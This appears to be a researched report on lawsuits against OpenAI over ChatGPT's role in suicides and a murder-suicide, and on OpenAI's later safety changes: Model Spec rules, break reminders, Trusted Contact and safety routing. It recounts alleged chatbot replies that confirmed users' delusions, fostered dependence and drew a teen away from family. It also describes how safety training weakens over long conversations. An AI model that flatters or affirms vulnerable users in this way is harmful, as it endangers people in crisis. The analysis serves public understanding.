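On 25 November 2025, the day it answered the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said its goal was to handle lawsuits involving mental health "with care, transparency, and respect", and published four principles for them. It promised to start with the facts, make its case respectfully, treat private information sensitively, and keep improving its technology whatever happened in court.

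OpenAI gave Adam Raine's chat transcripts to the court under seal, but its answer openly described parts of his mental health history. The public could therefore read OpenAI's account of the chats but not check it against the transcripts. On 17 December, the company added an update saying that the Raines had chosen to keep only "a select portion" of the transcripts under seal, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

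The family's choice weakens the argument for secrecy, because Adam's parents have the strongest privacy interest in those conversations. Some privacy interest remains, since Adam also wrote about his brother and other people. Under California's court rules, records are open by default, and a judge must find an overriding reason before sealing them. A mostly public record would also let outsiders check whether the Raines had quoted the chats selectively, as OpenAI complained.

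OpenAI discussed the lawsuits again on 27 February 2026 in *An update on our mental health-related work*, a post that also announced new safety features. By then, plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that they intended to file new cases. OpenAI repeated its four principles and asked readers to "reserve judgment", saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

That warning about complaints is fair and applies to answers too. But OpenAI presumably holds much of the missing evidence, including its safety test records and the internal discussions behind its rules for self-harm conversations. It had also supported the coordination that put the cases on hold and filed its own motion for a stay, so the facts were slow to emerge partly because of its own choices.

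### The request about Adam's memorial

In October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its principles, the Financial Times reported that the company's lawyers had asked the Raines for material about their son Adam's memorial. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, the request covered "all documents relating to memorial services or events", including videos, photographs, eulogies, guestbooks and attendance lists. The family's lawyers called it "unusual" and "intentional harassment". The legal news site Above the Law (2025) ridiculed OpenAI for asking a mourning family who had attended their son's service.

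In its December update, OpenAI said it would seek only information relevant to the case. It presented this as one of the four principles it had already published, but none of them mentions what it would ask families to hand over. The February post repeated the commitment, and neither post mentions the memorial.

A defence lawyer could justify the request on two grounds. Wrongful death damages compensate parents for the relationship they lost, so eulogies and photographs may be relevant to the amount. A guest list would help OpenAI find people who knew Adam, which matters because its answer to the complaint relied on his statements that he had reached out to people who ignored him. California allows discovery of material that is not itself evidence but may lead to some.

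A judge can still limit a request if the intrusion clearly outweighs the likely benefit, and the Raines had a good argument that this one went too far. OpenAI could instead have asked them to name Adam's closest friends, relatives and teachers. A guestbook also includes people who barely knew him, and a eulogy is a poor guide to a person's state of mind because mourners choose what to mention. The request's wording is better evidence of intrusion than of deliberate harassment, since lawyers routinely ask for "all documents" first and narrow the request later. Still, OpenAI or its lawyers should have foreseen that this request would look bad.

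### How the California cases came together

Coordination is a California procedure for lawsuits in different counties that share important questions of fact or law. One judge takes over evidence-gathering, motions and scheduling for all of them. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, and the judge does not have to try the claims together.

Lawyers for the seven November plaintiffs petitioned on 14 November 2025 to have the cases handled together. They included the Raine case as the eighth, although another firm, Edelson PC, represented the family. In a memorandum published with the later order of the Superior Court of California, they argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product. They expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses before trial, and to review terabytes of data. If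 the cases proceeded separately, they argued, the same witnesses might have to testify repeatedly, and judges might reach opposite conclusions on the same legal issue. The lawyers were also investigating dozens of other possible claims.

They did not have to show that the cases were alike in every respect to have them coordinated. They relied on a 1992 appeal decision, *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, which favoured coordinating 600 breast implant lawsuits even though these involved different manufacturers, designs and injuries. The ChatGPT cases had more in common than those lawsuits did. Each user's medical history will matter a great deal in deciding whether ChatGPT caused the harm, but the plaintiffs can jointly gather the evidence about OpenAI and leave those histories for the individual trials.

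The memorandum argued that all the cases were at an early stage and that discovery had not begun in any of them. That was already out of date, because OpenAI had sent the Raines its request about the memorial by October. OpenAI filed its answer in the Raine case eleven days after the petition, which moved that case further ahead of the others.

In December the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, assigned Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court to consider the petition, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026). In January he received notice of four more cases. OpenAI and Altman filed a brief supporting coordination. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which was suing over a killing in Connecticut, opposed coordination.

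Edelson PC represented both opponents. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) fits this, as it describes objections from one plaintiffs' lawyer. Murphy heard the arguments on 30 January and granted the petition on 3 February. The newspaper counted 13 cases, but the written order lists 12. The extra case may be *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, which Murphy left out because he had no confirmation that its lawyers had given proper notice.

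### Who gained from coordination

For OpenAI, coordination meant one set of motions and one main exchange of documents, and made it less likely that its engineers would have to testify repeatedly. It also reduced the chance of an early, separate trial for the Raines, which OpenAI had good reason to avoid because their case involves a 16-year-old and an extensive record of his chats. But coordination also concentrated the company's risk, because if the coordination judge decides that ChatGPT is a product, that decision will probably shape every case in the group.

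Through coordination, the November plaintiffs could share the cost of experts and of searching OpenAI's records. They also expected it to help them settle, writing in their memorandum that settlements in large injury litigation almost always depend on bringing the individual cases together through coordination or a similar procedure.

The Raines had more to lose from coordination because it tied their schedule to cases that had barely started. Theirs was the oldest case, OpenAI had already answered it, and the two sides had begun discovery. Coordination also threatened Edelson PC's control, because a coordination judge usually appoints lead counsel to act for all the plaintiffs on shared issues. First County Bank had a further reason to object, since its case concerns a woman killed by a ChatGPT user, not a user who came to harm.

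### What the stay did

Murphy's order stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. Until then, nobody could file a discovery motion or pursue a challenge to a complaint, such as a demurrer, but the parties still had to discuss existing discovery disputes in good faith. Murphy had been due to hear OpenAI's own motion for a stay on 19 February, but he took it off the calendar because it was now unnecessary.

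During the stay, neither side could ask a judge to compel discovery, whether the Raines wanted OpenAI's internal documents or OpenAI wanted the guestbook from the Raines. But a delay usually hurts a plaintiff more than a defendant, especially a plaintiff who is pressing for an early trial.

The Raines had the best prospect of a trial in 2026, but the stay made that much harder. The stay lasted at least until the end of February, when OpenAI wrote that the court had yet to assign the coordination judge. Even after the stay ended, the family's schedule would depend on that judge, who would have a growing group of cases to organise. Murphy's order set no trial date. The coordination judge could still choose the Raine case for an early trial, and its head start would be a reason to do so.

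### The Soelberg killings

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Both estates have sued OpenAI in different courts.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI on 11 December 2025 in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Fortune (2025) reported that the bank also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. The case is one of the twelve that Murphy coordinated.

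The bank had less evidence at the start than the Raines, who had their son's account. Its complaint refers to conversations that Soelberg posted on social media, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The bank says that in these conversations ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking and built it into a world of conspiracies with him at its centre. Soelberg chose what to post, so the posts may not be typical of what ChatGPT told him. The bank would need the rest of his chats, from his account or from OpenAI, to show how the delusions developed and whether ChatGPT ever challenged them.

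Some of OpenAI's defences from the Raine case do not apply well here. The bank's claim does not depend on Adams having used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can hardly blame her for misusing it or breaking its terms. But causation is harder for the bank to prove. It has to connect ChatGPT's replies to Soelberg's delusions and those delusions to a killing, and OpenAI can argue that an intentional crime by someone else breaks the causal link.

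Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December. Emily Lyons, its administrator, makes the same kinds of claim, but her case centres on his suicide. She alleges that over hundreds of hours GPT-4o told him that he was sane, that his brain contained computer chips and that people he knew wanted to kill him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that her complaint also says he had struggled with alcohol and had divorced in 2018. OpenAI can use that history to dispute causation, much as it used Adam Raine's.

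### The federal ruling of April 2026

On 10 March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case or pause it while the state litigation went ahead. It argued that letting both continue would waste court resources and produce piecemeal litigation, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). It also accused the plaintiffs of shopping for a favourable court and trying to recover damages twice for the same events.

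OpenAI relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision. A federal court normally has to hear a case within its jurisdiction even when a state court is hearing a similar one, but the doctrine allows it to decline in exceptional circumstances.

Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. One question is whether GPT-4o encouraged violence against others in a way that caused Adams's death, and a separate one is whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The failure-to-warn claims could also have different outcomes, because OpenAI may have known more about one danger than the other.

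In the ruling, Seeborg also wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that federal courts must give way to parallel state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He added that duplicate proceedings are common and that federal courts routinely handle claims of this kind.

OpenAI's practical point was reasonable, because both estates will need Soelberg's chats, testimony from many of the same employees and expert evidence on the same delusions. Its complaint about double recovery was weaker, because the two estates are seeking compensation for different deaths. A court can also prevent overlapping awards later without stopping a case at the outset.

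Lyons won only the right to continue in federal court. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused either death. But OpenAI now has to defend itself before two judges who may disagree on those issues. A federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind the state courts, though a well-reasoned ruling from either judge could influence the other.

### A new defence when the victim is a stranger

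Unlike the Raine case, the Adams case raises the question of what an AI company owes to people its users hurt. In the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI replied that it had no duty to warn, Law360 reported.

OpenAI's answer to the Raines had instead relied on Adam's history and conduct. OpenAI could also make the Florida argument against First County Bank. If the court found no legal duty, the dispute over causation would never reach a jury.

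The bank may have a better reply than the Florida plaintiff, because both estates say ChatGPT talked with Soelberg about his mother as an enemy. On that account, the chats pointed to a particular person at risk. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient threatens. Extending that duty to a chatbot company would be a large step, since therapists have professional training and a defined relationship with each patient. But the estates also accuse OpenAI of making the danger worse, and a company can have a duty not to create a risk even if it has no duty to report one.

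### The coordinated cases by December 2026

The California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431, has grown quickly. In March 2026 the Judicial Council agreed to coordinate the first 10 cases, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) from Focal News, a small local news site.

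| Date | Stage | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | Plaintiffs' petition | 8 |
| 3 February 2026 | Murphy's order | 12 |
| March 2026 | Judicial Council's initial batch | 10 |
| Later in 2026 | Appointment of co-lead counsel | 19 |
| 1 December 2026 | Focal News' count | 33 |

The co-lead counsel is Rachel Lanier, whose firm represents Zane Shamblin's parents and joined the original petition. According to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, she helped lead the trial team in *KGM v. Meta*, in which a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction. Her appointment gives a central role to a firm that wanted the cases coordinated. Edelson PC had opposed coordination.

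Schulman will have to address OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) compares two earlier rulings that illustrate his options. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim after finding that Facebook was more like a service than a product. In the federal litigation over teenagers' social media addiction, the judge declined to classify whole platforms and examined each disputed feature separately.

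The feature-by-feature method would suit the ChatGPT plaintiffs, because they already challenge specific features such as memory and follow-up prompts. It would work less well for a complaint about what ChatGPT wrote in a particular reply, which is harder to separate from the service as a whole. Neither ruling binds Schulman, because *Jacobs* came from another California trial court and the social media decision from a federal one.

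The newest cases also cover events after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. On 14 October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations without his asking, and that it neither ended the chats nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March. If those dates are right, he had the most serious conversations with a later model, so OpenAI cannot attribute the alleged failures only to a model it has withdrawn.

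Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habibs, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame an earlier illness, as it did in the Raine case. But the lack of another known cause would not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, and a teenager can hide distress from his family. The group also sued on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT brought on psychosis from which they are now recovering. The group expects all three cases to join the San Francisco proceeding.

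The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, fifteen months after the Raines sued.

### State attorneys general

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states filed separately but share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages.

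They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, and say its sycophancy and imitation of emotion are ways of making users dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

These suits may avoid the families' hardest problem, which is proving that the product caused a particular death. Under consumer protection law, a state can often seek penalties for a misleading claim without that proof. The states still have to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and a general promise to improve safety is harder to attack than a specific factual claim. OpenAI's public reassurances therefore carry a legal risk, even if they help its reputation while the families' cases are pending.

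## What did OpenAI change in how ChatGPT answers people in distress?

OpenAI kept its basic instruction that ChatGPT should refuse to help with self-harm but keep talking to the person. Between August 2025 and May 2026, it also trained newer models to notice less obvious signs of danger, stop confirming delusions and encourage contact with other people, and it built a way to alert a friend or relative. The Raines object to the basic instruction itself, which OpenAI had published more than a year before they sued.

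### The rules before the lawsuits

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, titled *Large Language Model Spec*, on 8 May 2024. The draft covers suicide in both its rules and its defaults. Under the rules, which users and outside developers could not override, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Under the defaults, which they could override, the assistant should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources. It also "should not change or quit the conversation".

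OpenAI's sample replies show that if a user asks for suicide methods, the assistant should refuse and suggest help. If a user writes that he might kill himself, it should express sympathy, suggest that he contact someone he trusts and list crisis lines. In one example of a bad reply, the assistant expresses discomfort and changes the subject. So the instruction to stay was meant to keep ChatGPT from dismissing people, and did not require it to answer whatever they asked.

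Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT gave outright refusals when it launched in 2022, and presents the draft as a reversal of them. The amended Raine complaint calls the 2024 instructions an "unresolvable contradiction" because ChatGPT had to keep discussing self-harm while somehow not reinforcing it. It also says OpenAI banned encouragement of self-harm "only after instructing it to remain in the conversation".

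The published text does not support that last point. The ban comes first in the document and outranks the instruction to stay. The two are also compatible in principle, since a crisis counsellor follows both. But a model that keeps talking to a suicidal person for months has many more chances to break the ban, and the passage on mental health gives no guidance for a conversation that long.

The dates also complicate the family's account. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", so this text cannot have shaped GPT-4o, which came out five days later. Earlier guidance could have, because the draft drew on documents OpenAI already used, according to the company's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI also says it had trained its models since early 2023 to answer talk of self-harm with supportive language. If so, it gave up flat refusals more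 than a year before GPT-4o. The company's internal training instructions would show when the change happened.

Second, the complaint alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed content" on 12 February 2025. The February revision, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), moved the self-harm ban but kept it word for word, at the highest level of authority, with a sample refusal to discuss methods. In 2024 the ban was listed under information hazards, meaning dangerous instructions such as those for weapons. In February, OpenAI moved information hazards into a group called disallowed content and put self-harm in a different group, headed "Take extra care in risky situations". The complaint quotes a line about preventing "imminent real-world harm" as the replacement, but that line belongs to a separate rule about dangers such as gas leaks and unsteady scaffolding.

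The move even made the ban stricter in one respect. The 2024 draft exempted the analysis of user-supplied material from all its rules. In February, OpenAI limited this exemption to restricted and sensitive content, so it no longer applied to self-harm.

Other edits fit the Raines' theory better. OpenAI changed "should not" to "should never" in the rule against changing or quitting the conversation. It expanded the sample refusal, which it had abbreviated in 2024, to three paragraphs ending with an offer to keep listening. It also told the assistant to refuse requests only when its rules required it to. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) explained the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom that left safety guardrails in place. Together, these edits encouraged ChatGPT to be warmer and more available, though not to help anyone with suicide.

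### Refusing, leaving or staying

ChatGPT can refuse to give information about suicide methods and still talk about why the person wants it. The complaint does not distinguish between refusing to give the information and refusing to have that conversation.

The clinical case for withholding information about suicide methods is strong. Restricting access to lethal means is among the best-supported ways to prevent suicide, partly because the most dangerous phase of a crisis is often short. Refusing to discuss suicide at all is harder to defend. Studies of screening have generally found that asking people about suicidal thoughts does not make them more suicidal, and someone who has just disclosed such thoughts may feel rejected by a flat refusal.

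In its rule, OpenAI gives too little weight to the reasons for ending a chat. A chatbot cannot examine anyone, and talking to it may make it easier for users to avoid telling another person about their distress. For someone in a manic or delusional state, the conversation itself may be doing harm, and lost sleep can make mania worse. Jacob Irwin might have benefited if ChatGPT had stopped answering well before his 1,460th message in 48 hours. But a suicidal user whose chat suddenly closes may be alone at the worst moment, or may turn to a less careful chatbot.

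Crisis lines are the best model for a chatbot that keeps talking to someone in distress. Their counsellors keep callers talking to calm them and agree on a next step. But a counsellor can also judge how urgent the danger is and, in an emergency, send help, which ChatGPT could not do in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) gives the example of a 29-year-old woman who, according to her mother, asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her, but it alerted nobody. A human therapist would have had to report the danger, though therapists' exact duties vary between US states. Continuing the conversation is therefore easier to justify when it soon brings in another person than when it resumes night after night.

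### The admission of 26 August 2025

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It referred only to "recent heartbreaking cases" and did not name the family.

OpenAI said it trained the model to respond with empathy and used classifiers to block replies that broke its rules, with stricter settings for minors and people who had not logged in. ChatGPT referred Americans to the 988 crisis line, Britons to Samaritans and others to an international directory. If a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers read the chat and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said that at the time it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In the Enneking case, however, the mother alleges that ChatGPT promised her son such a referral.

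OpenAI said its classifiers sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. It also said that in long exchanges, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said it was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations and researching how to make them work across separate ones, so that ChatGPT could respond appropriately if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then opened another.

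The same day, Psychiatric Times published a sceptical commentary titled *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025). The headline overstates what OpenAI had admitted. The company had acknowledged that its safeguards could fail vulnerable people, but not that ChatGPT had made anyone ill.

### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI did not explain in detail why ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. One of several possible causes is the sample conversations that developers partly train a model on. If most of these are short, the model gets little practice at refusing on the two-hundredth message. GPT-4o's lower score on multi-turn self-harm tests fits this explanation.

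A long conversation can also outweigh what the model learned about safety in training. The model writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it, so after hundreds of intimate and agreeable messages, the most likely reply is another one like them. A very long chat may exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. The earliest messages then drop out, perhaps including the one in which the user disclosed a suicide attempt.

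Memory can also carry an unhealthy pattern into a new chat. Irwin's saved memories included his supposed breakthroughs, so starting a new chat might not have given him a fresh view of them. A classifier that checks one message at a time can miss a danger that is obvious only across several weeks of messages.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Later that year, it described "safety summaries", which give the model relevant safety context from earlier. These summaries address lost or scattered warning signs more directly than another hotline message would. OpenAI still called risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

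### Break reminders and crisis lines

OpenAI made its first change to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued. That day, the company acknowledged in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". From then on, ChatGPT showed a pop-up during long sessions asking whether it was a good time for a break. Users could dismiss it by clicking "Keep chatting".

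A break reminder may help someone who has lost track of time. It does little for a person who believes he is about to make a historic discovery, or for a dependent user, who can take every suggested break and still return each morning. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it did not measure success by time spent, but did track whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. The plaintiffs can cite that tracking as a sign that the company still had an interest in habitual use.

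In its 26 August post, OpenAI promised more local helplines and a one-click link to emergency services, and by late October it reported that it had expanded access to hotlines. It also raised the idea of a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. It said this would take time, and the network was not among the safeguards it listed in May 2026.

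Better links remove a step for someone who is ready to call. But Adam Raine had received dozens of hotline alerts, so lacking a phone number was not the main problem in his case.

### The October 2025 model update

OpenAI made its biggest changes in a new version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* dates this version to 3 October. OpenAI explained its aims on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). People who still chose GPT-4o benefited only when ChatGPT switched a sensitive chat to another model.

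The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which is OpenAI's term for an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of other people, duties or wellbeing. For each, OpenAI wrote a guide to the warning signs and to good and bad replies, then used the guides to train the model and score its answers. It reported that replies that fell short of these standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less common.

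On the same day it put the main aims into a revised rulebook, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The table summarises its examples.

| The user | Reply OpenAI wants | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Believes television newscasters can read his thoughts | Acknowledges the experience and gently questions the belief | Agrees and adds supposed evidence |
| Feels close to "universal truths" after two nights without sleep and wants to fly abroad tomorrow | Suggests rest and talking to someone trusted | Praises the energy and finds flights |
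| Has lost his job and asks a practical question that, in context, suggests suicide | Expresses concern and points to crisis help | Offers sympathy, then answers the question |
| Wants to give up on friends who never understand | Suggests telling them how it feels or trying someone else | Agrees that people let you down |

OpenAI's rule on self-harm previously gave no guidance on indirect signals. The company then told the assistant to respond to a credible risk even if the user never mentioned suicide. This will produce some false alarms, which may irritate people with innocent questions, but missing a real crisis would be much worse.

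When a user expresses a delusion, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to acknowledge the feeling without agreeing with the belief. Clinicians often do this because agreement can strengthen a delusion, while blunt argument can end the person's trust. The right tone depends on how distressed the user is. OpenAI prefers gentle questions when a calm user mentions the newscasters, but marks the same questions as inadequate when the user is frightened. In another sample, a terrified user believes that aircraft are interfering with his mind, and ChatGPT tells him plainly that nothing outside can steal or insert his thoughts.

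These examples involve textbook symptoms, so they are easier to recognise than some of the cases in court. Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin at first brought ChatGPT ideas about mathematics and physics, rather than describing persecution or mind-reading. In such cases, a model has to recognise when enthusiasm for an idea has become a delusion, without treating every ambitious amateur as ill.

To address emotional reliance, OpenAI added a rule called "Respect real-world ties". The assistant may be warm, but it must not take part in a relationship that weakens the user's ability or desire to connect with people. One reply that OpenAI rejects includes the words "I see you like they never could", which closely resemble what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Adam Raine about his brother.

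The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* interprets the update as a retreat from OpenAI's earlier effort to make ChatGPT more humanlike. It cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competition. The new rule, at least as written, goes against that strategy.

OpenAI's October text kept the instruction that the Raines attack, to "never change or quit the conversation". The sample reply about aircraft recommends a doctor, a friend or 988, but ends with "Let's keep talking" and a question about what frightens the user most. In the sample on emotional reliance, ChatGPT encourages the user to see people and also says it can be there "anytime". Both replies are far better than those quoted in the lawsuits, but they still contain two of the features the plaintiffs object to, the follow-up question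 and constant availability.

### The clinicians and the expert council

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the October work. Some wrote ideal answers, some rated replies from different model versions, and others analysed responses or advised on the approach. They came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries.

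The clinicians' involvement makes the target behaviours more credible than rules written by engineers alone, but those behaviours are not settled medical practice. When clinicians judged the same replies, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI had to decide what the model should learn.

The separate Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has a broader role. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), its 2 September preview of the next 120 days of safety work, OpenAI said the council would advise on products, research and policy, while OpenAI remained accountable for its own choices. OpenAI introduced the members on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They had already helped word alerts to parents and would go on to discuss how ChatGPT should behave in complex or sensitive situations.

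The main criticism of OpenAI's wellness council was that it did not include a suicide prevention expert (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, Ars Technica). *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (ICT Health, 2025) made the same criticism, adding that a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide made the omission particularly concerning. The members' fields included children's use of media, digital mental health and human-computer interaction.

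OpenAI was also consulting clinicians from the physician network, including specialists in crisis intervention, which partly answers this criticism. But OpenAI named only the council's members in its announcements, not the network's clinicians, so outsiders cannot easily check who supplied the expertise on suicide. OpenAI could have fixed that simply by adding a recognised specialist to the council. The council can also only advise OpenAI and cannot block a release.

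OpenAI's council on AI and well-being started with eight members, from institutions including Stanford and Oxford, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* in Becker's Behavioral Health. OpenAI's page on the council later listed six members, none with a post at Stanford or Oxford.

Around the time of the launch, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had mitigated "serious mental health issues" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*). His claim was confident, given that the wellness council had only just held its first session. Two weeks later, the company wrote that there was "more to do".

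### Trusted contact

Even after these changes, ChatGPT could not tell anyone that an adult was in danger. OpenAI first mentioned a possible solution in August 2025, said in February 2026 that it would arrive soon, and began introducing it as Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature as an extension of the alerts that parents could already receive.

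An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend, relative or carer, as a contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated systems then detect talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. According to Android Authority, the reviewers decide whether to notify the contact.

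The contact receives a short email, text message or app notification saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way. It asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so, but does not include quotations or a transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

The feature is the closest ChatGPT has come to what Axios expected of a therapist, but it only works if the user has already set it up. The people who most need it may be too isolated to name a contact, or may remove the contact as their condition worsens. An hour can also be too long in an emergency, so ChatGPT still recommends crisis lines and emergency services.

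The privacy objection is that OpenAI's staff may read very intimate messages. In August 2025, the company said it was not reporting self-harm to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. Users who know that strangers may review their chats, and that a relative may hear about them, might hide the thoughts the system is meant to detect.

OpenAI reduces the intrusion by making the feature optional, warning the user first and keeping the message brief. It could avoid human review only by letting software send the alerts, but then misunderstandings would probably frighten more families. The trade-off seems reasonable for an adult who has chosen the contact and understands that staff may read the chat. OpenAI therefore needs to explain the staff review at sign-up as clearly as it promises that the contact will not see a transcript.

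## Why did ChatGPT start switching models during sensitive chats?

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen, because it considered its reasoning models safer in a crisis. Unlike GPT-4o, a reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it replies. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying users in August, after they protested its removal. The switching, which OpenAI called safety routing, let those users keep GPT-4o for most of a conversation while another model answered the messages that seemed most risky.

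### OpenAI's reason

On 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about its next 120 days of safety work. OpenAI wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It gave signs of "acute distress" as an example of a trigger.

According to the post, OpenAI's tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate into breaking them. OpenAI credits a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to refer to them while it reasons. GPT-4o starts writing its reply immediately, while a model that first reasons through the conversation is more likely to connect, for example, a practical question with a message about hopelessness shortly before it.

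Reasoning is also slower and uses more computing power, which is a good argument for reserving it for a small share of messages.

### How a single message changes models

Each time the user sends a message, a classifier checks it along with the conversation so far. If the classifier finds signs of distress, another model writes that one reply in the same chat. Otherwise, the model the user chose replies.

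Suppose GPT-4o is helping a woman plan a birthday dinner and suggests lasagne. She writes that she has been crying since the morning and doesn't know how she will get through the evening. The classifier flags this message, and a reasoning model answers it, perhaps asking what has happened and whether a friend could come over early. When she next asks how long to bake the lasagne, GPT-4o answers again.

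The quick return to GPT-4o keeps the interruption short, but a person in danger may follow a disclosure with a question that looks as ordinary as the one about the oven. If the classifier misses the connection, GPT-4o answers the question that most needs the reasoning model. The reasoning model's earlier reply stays in the chat, however, and may make GPT-4o's next answers more careful.

Switching is also poorly suited to delusions like Allan Brooks's, which grew out of excitement. A classifier designed to detect acute distress might have flagged little until late in his conversations.

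### The ordinary GPT-5 router

ChatGPT already had a router for a different purpose. GPT-5, launched on 7 August 2025, is a family of models, some fast and others slower but more thorough. The router chooses between them automatically (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman promoted the router as a replacement for the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess".

The ordinary router gives a quick answer to a simple request, such as one for a synonym, and sends a harder one, such as a difficult proof, to a model that thinks for longer. Safety routing builds on the same technology but responds to signs of risk. It also overrides the choice of a user who has selected GPT-4o, whereas the ordinary router acts for users who have left the decision to OpenAI by selecting GPT-5's automatic mode.

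### The dispute of September 2025

OpenAI did not announce the day the switching began, and users discovered it themselves. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) reports that on 27 September someone posted technical data from ChatGPT on X, which showed that an undocumented model named gpt-5-chat-safety was writing some of the replies. Lex is a ChatGPT user who investigated the system independently.

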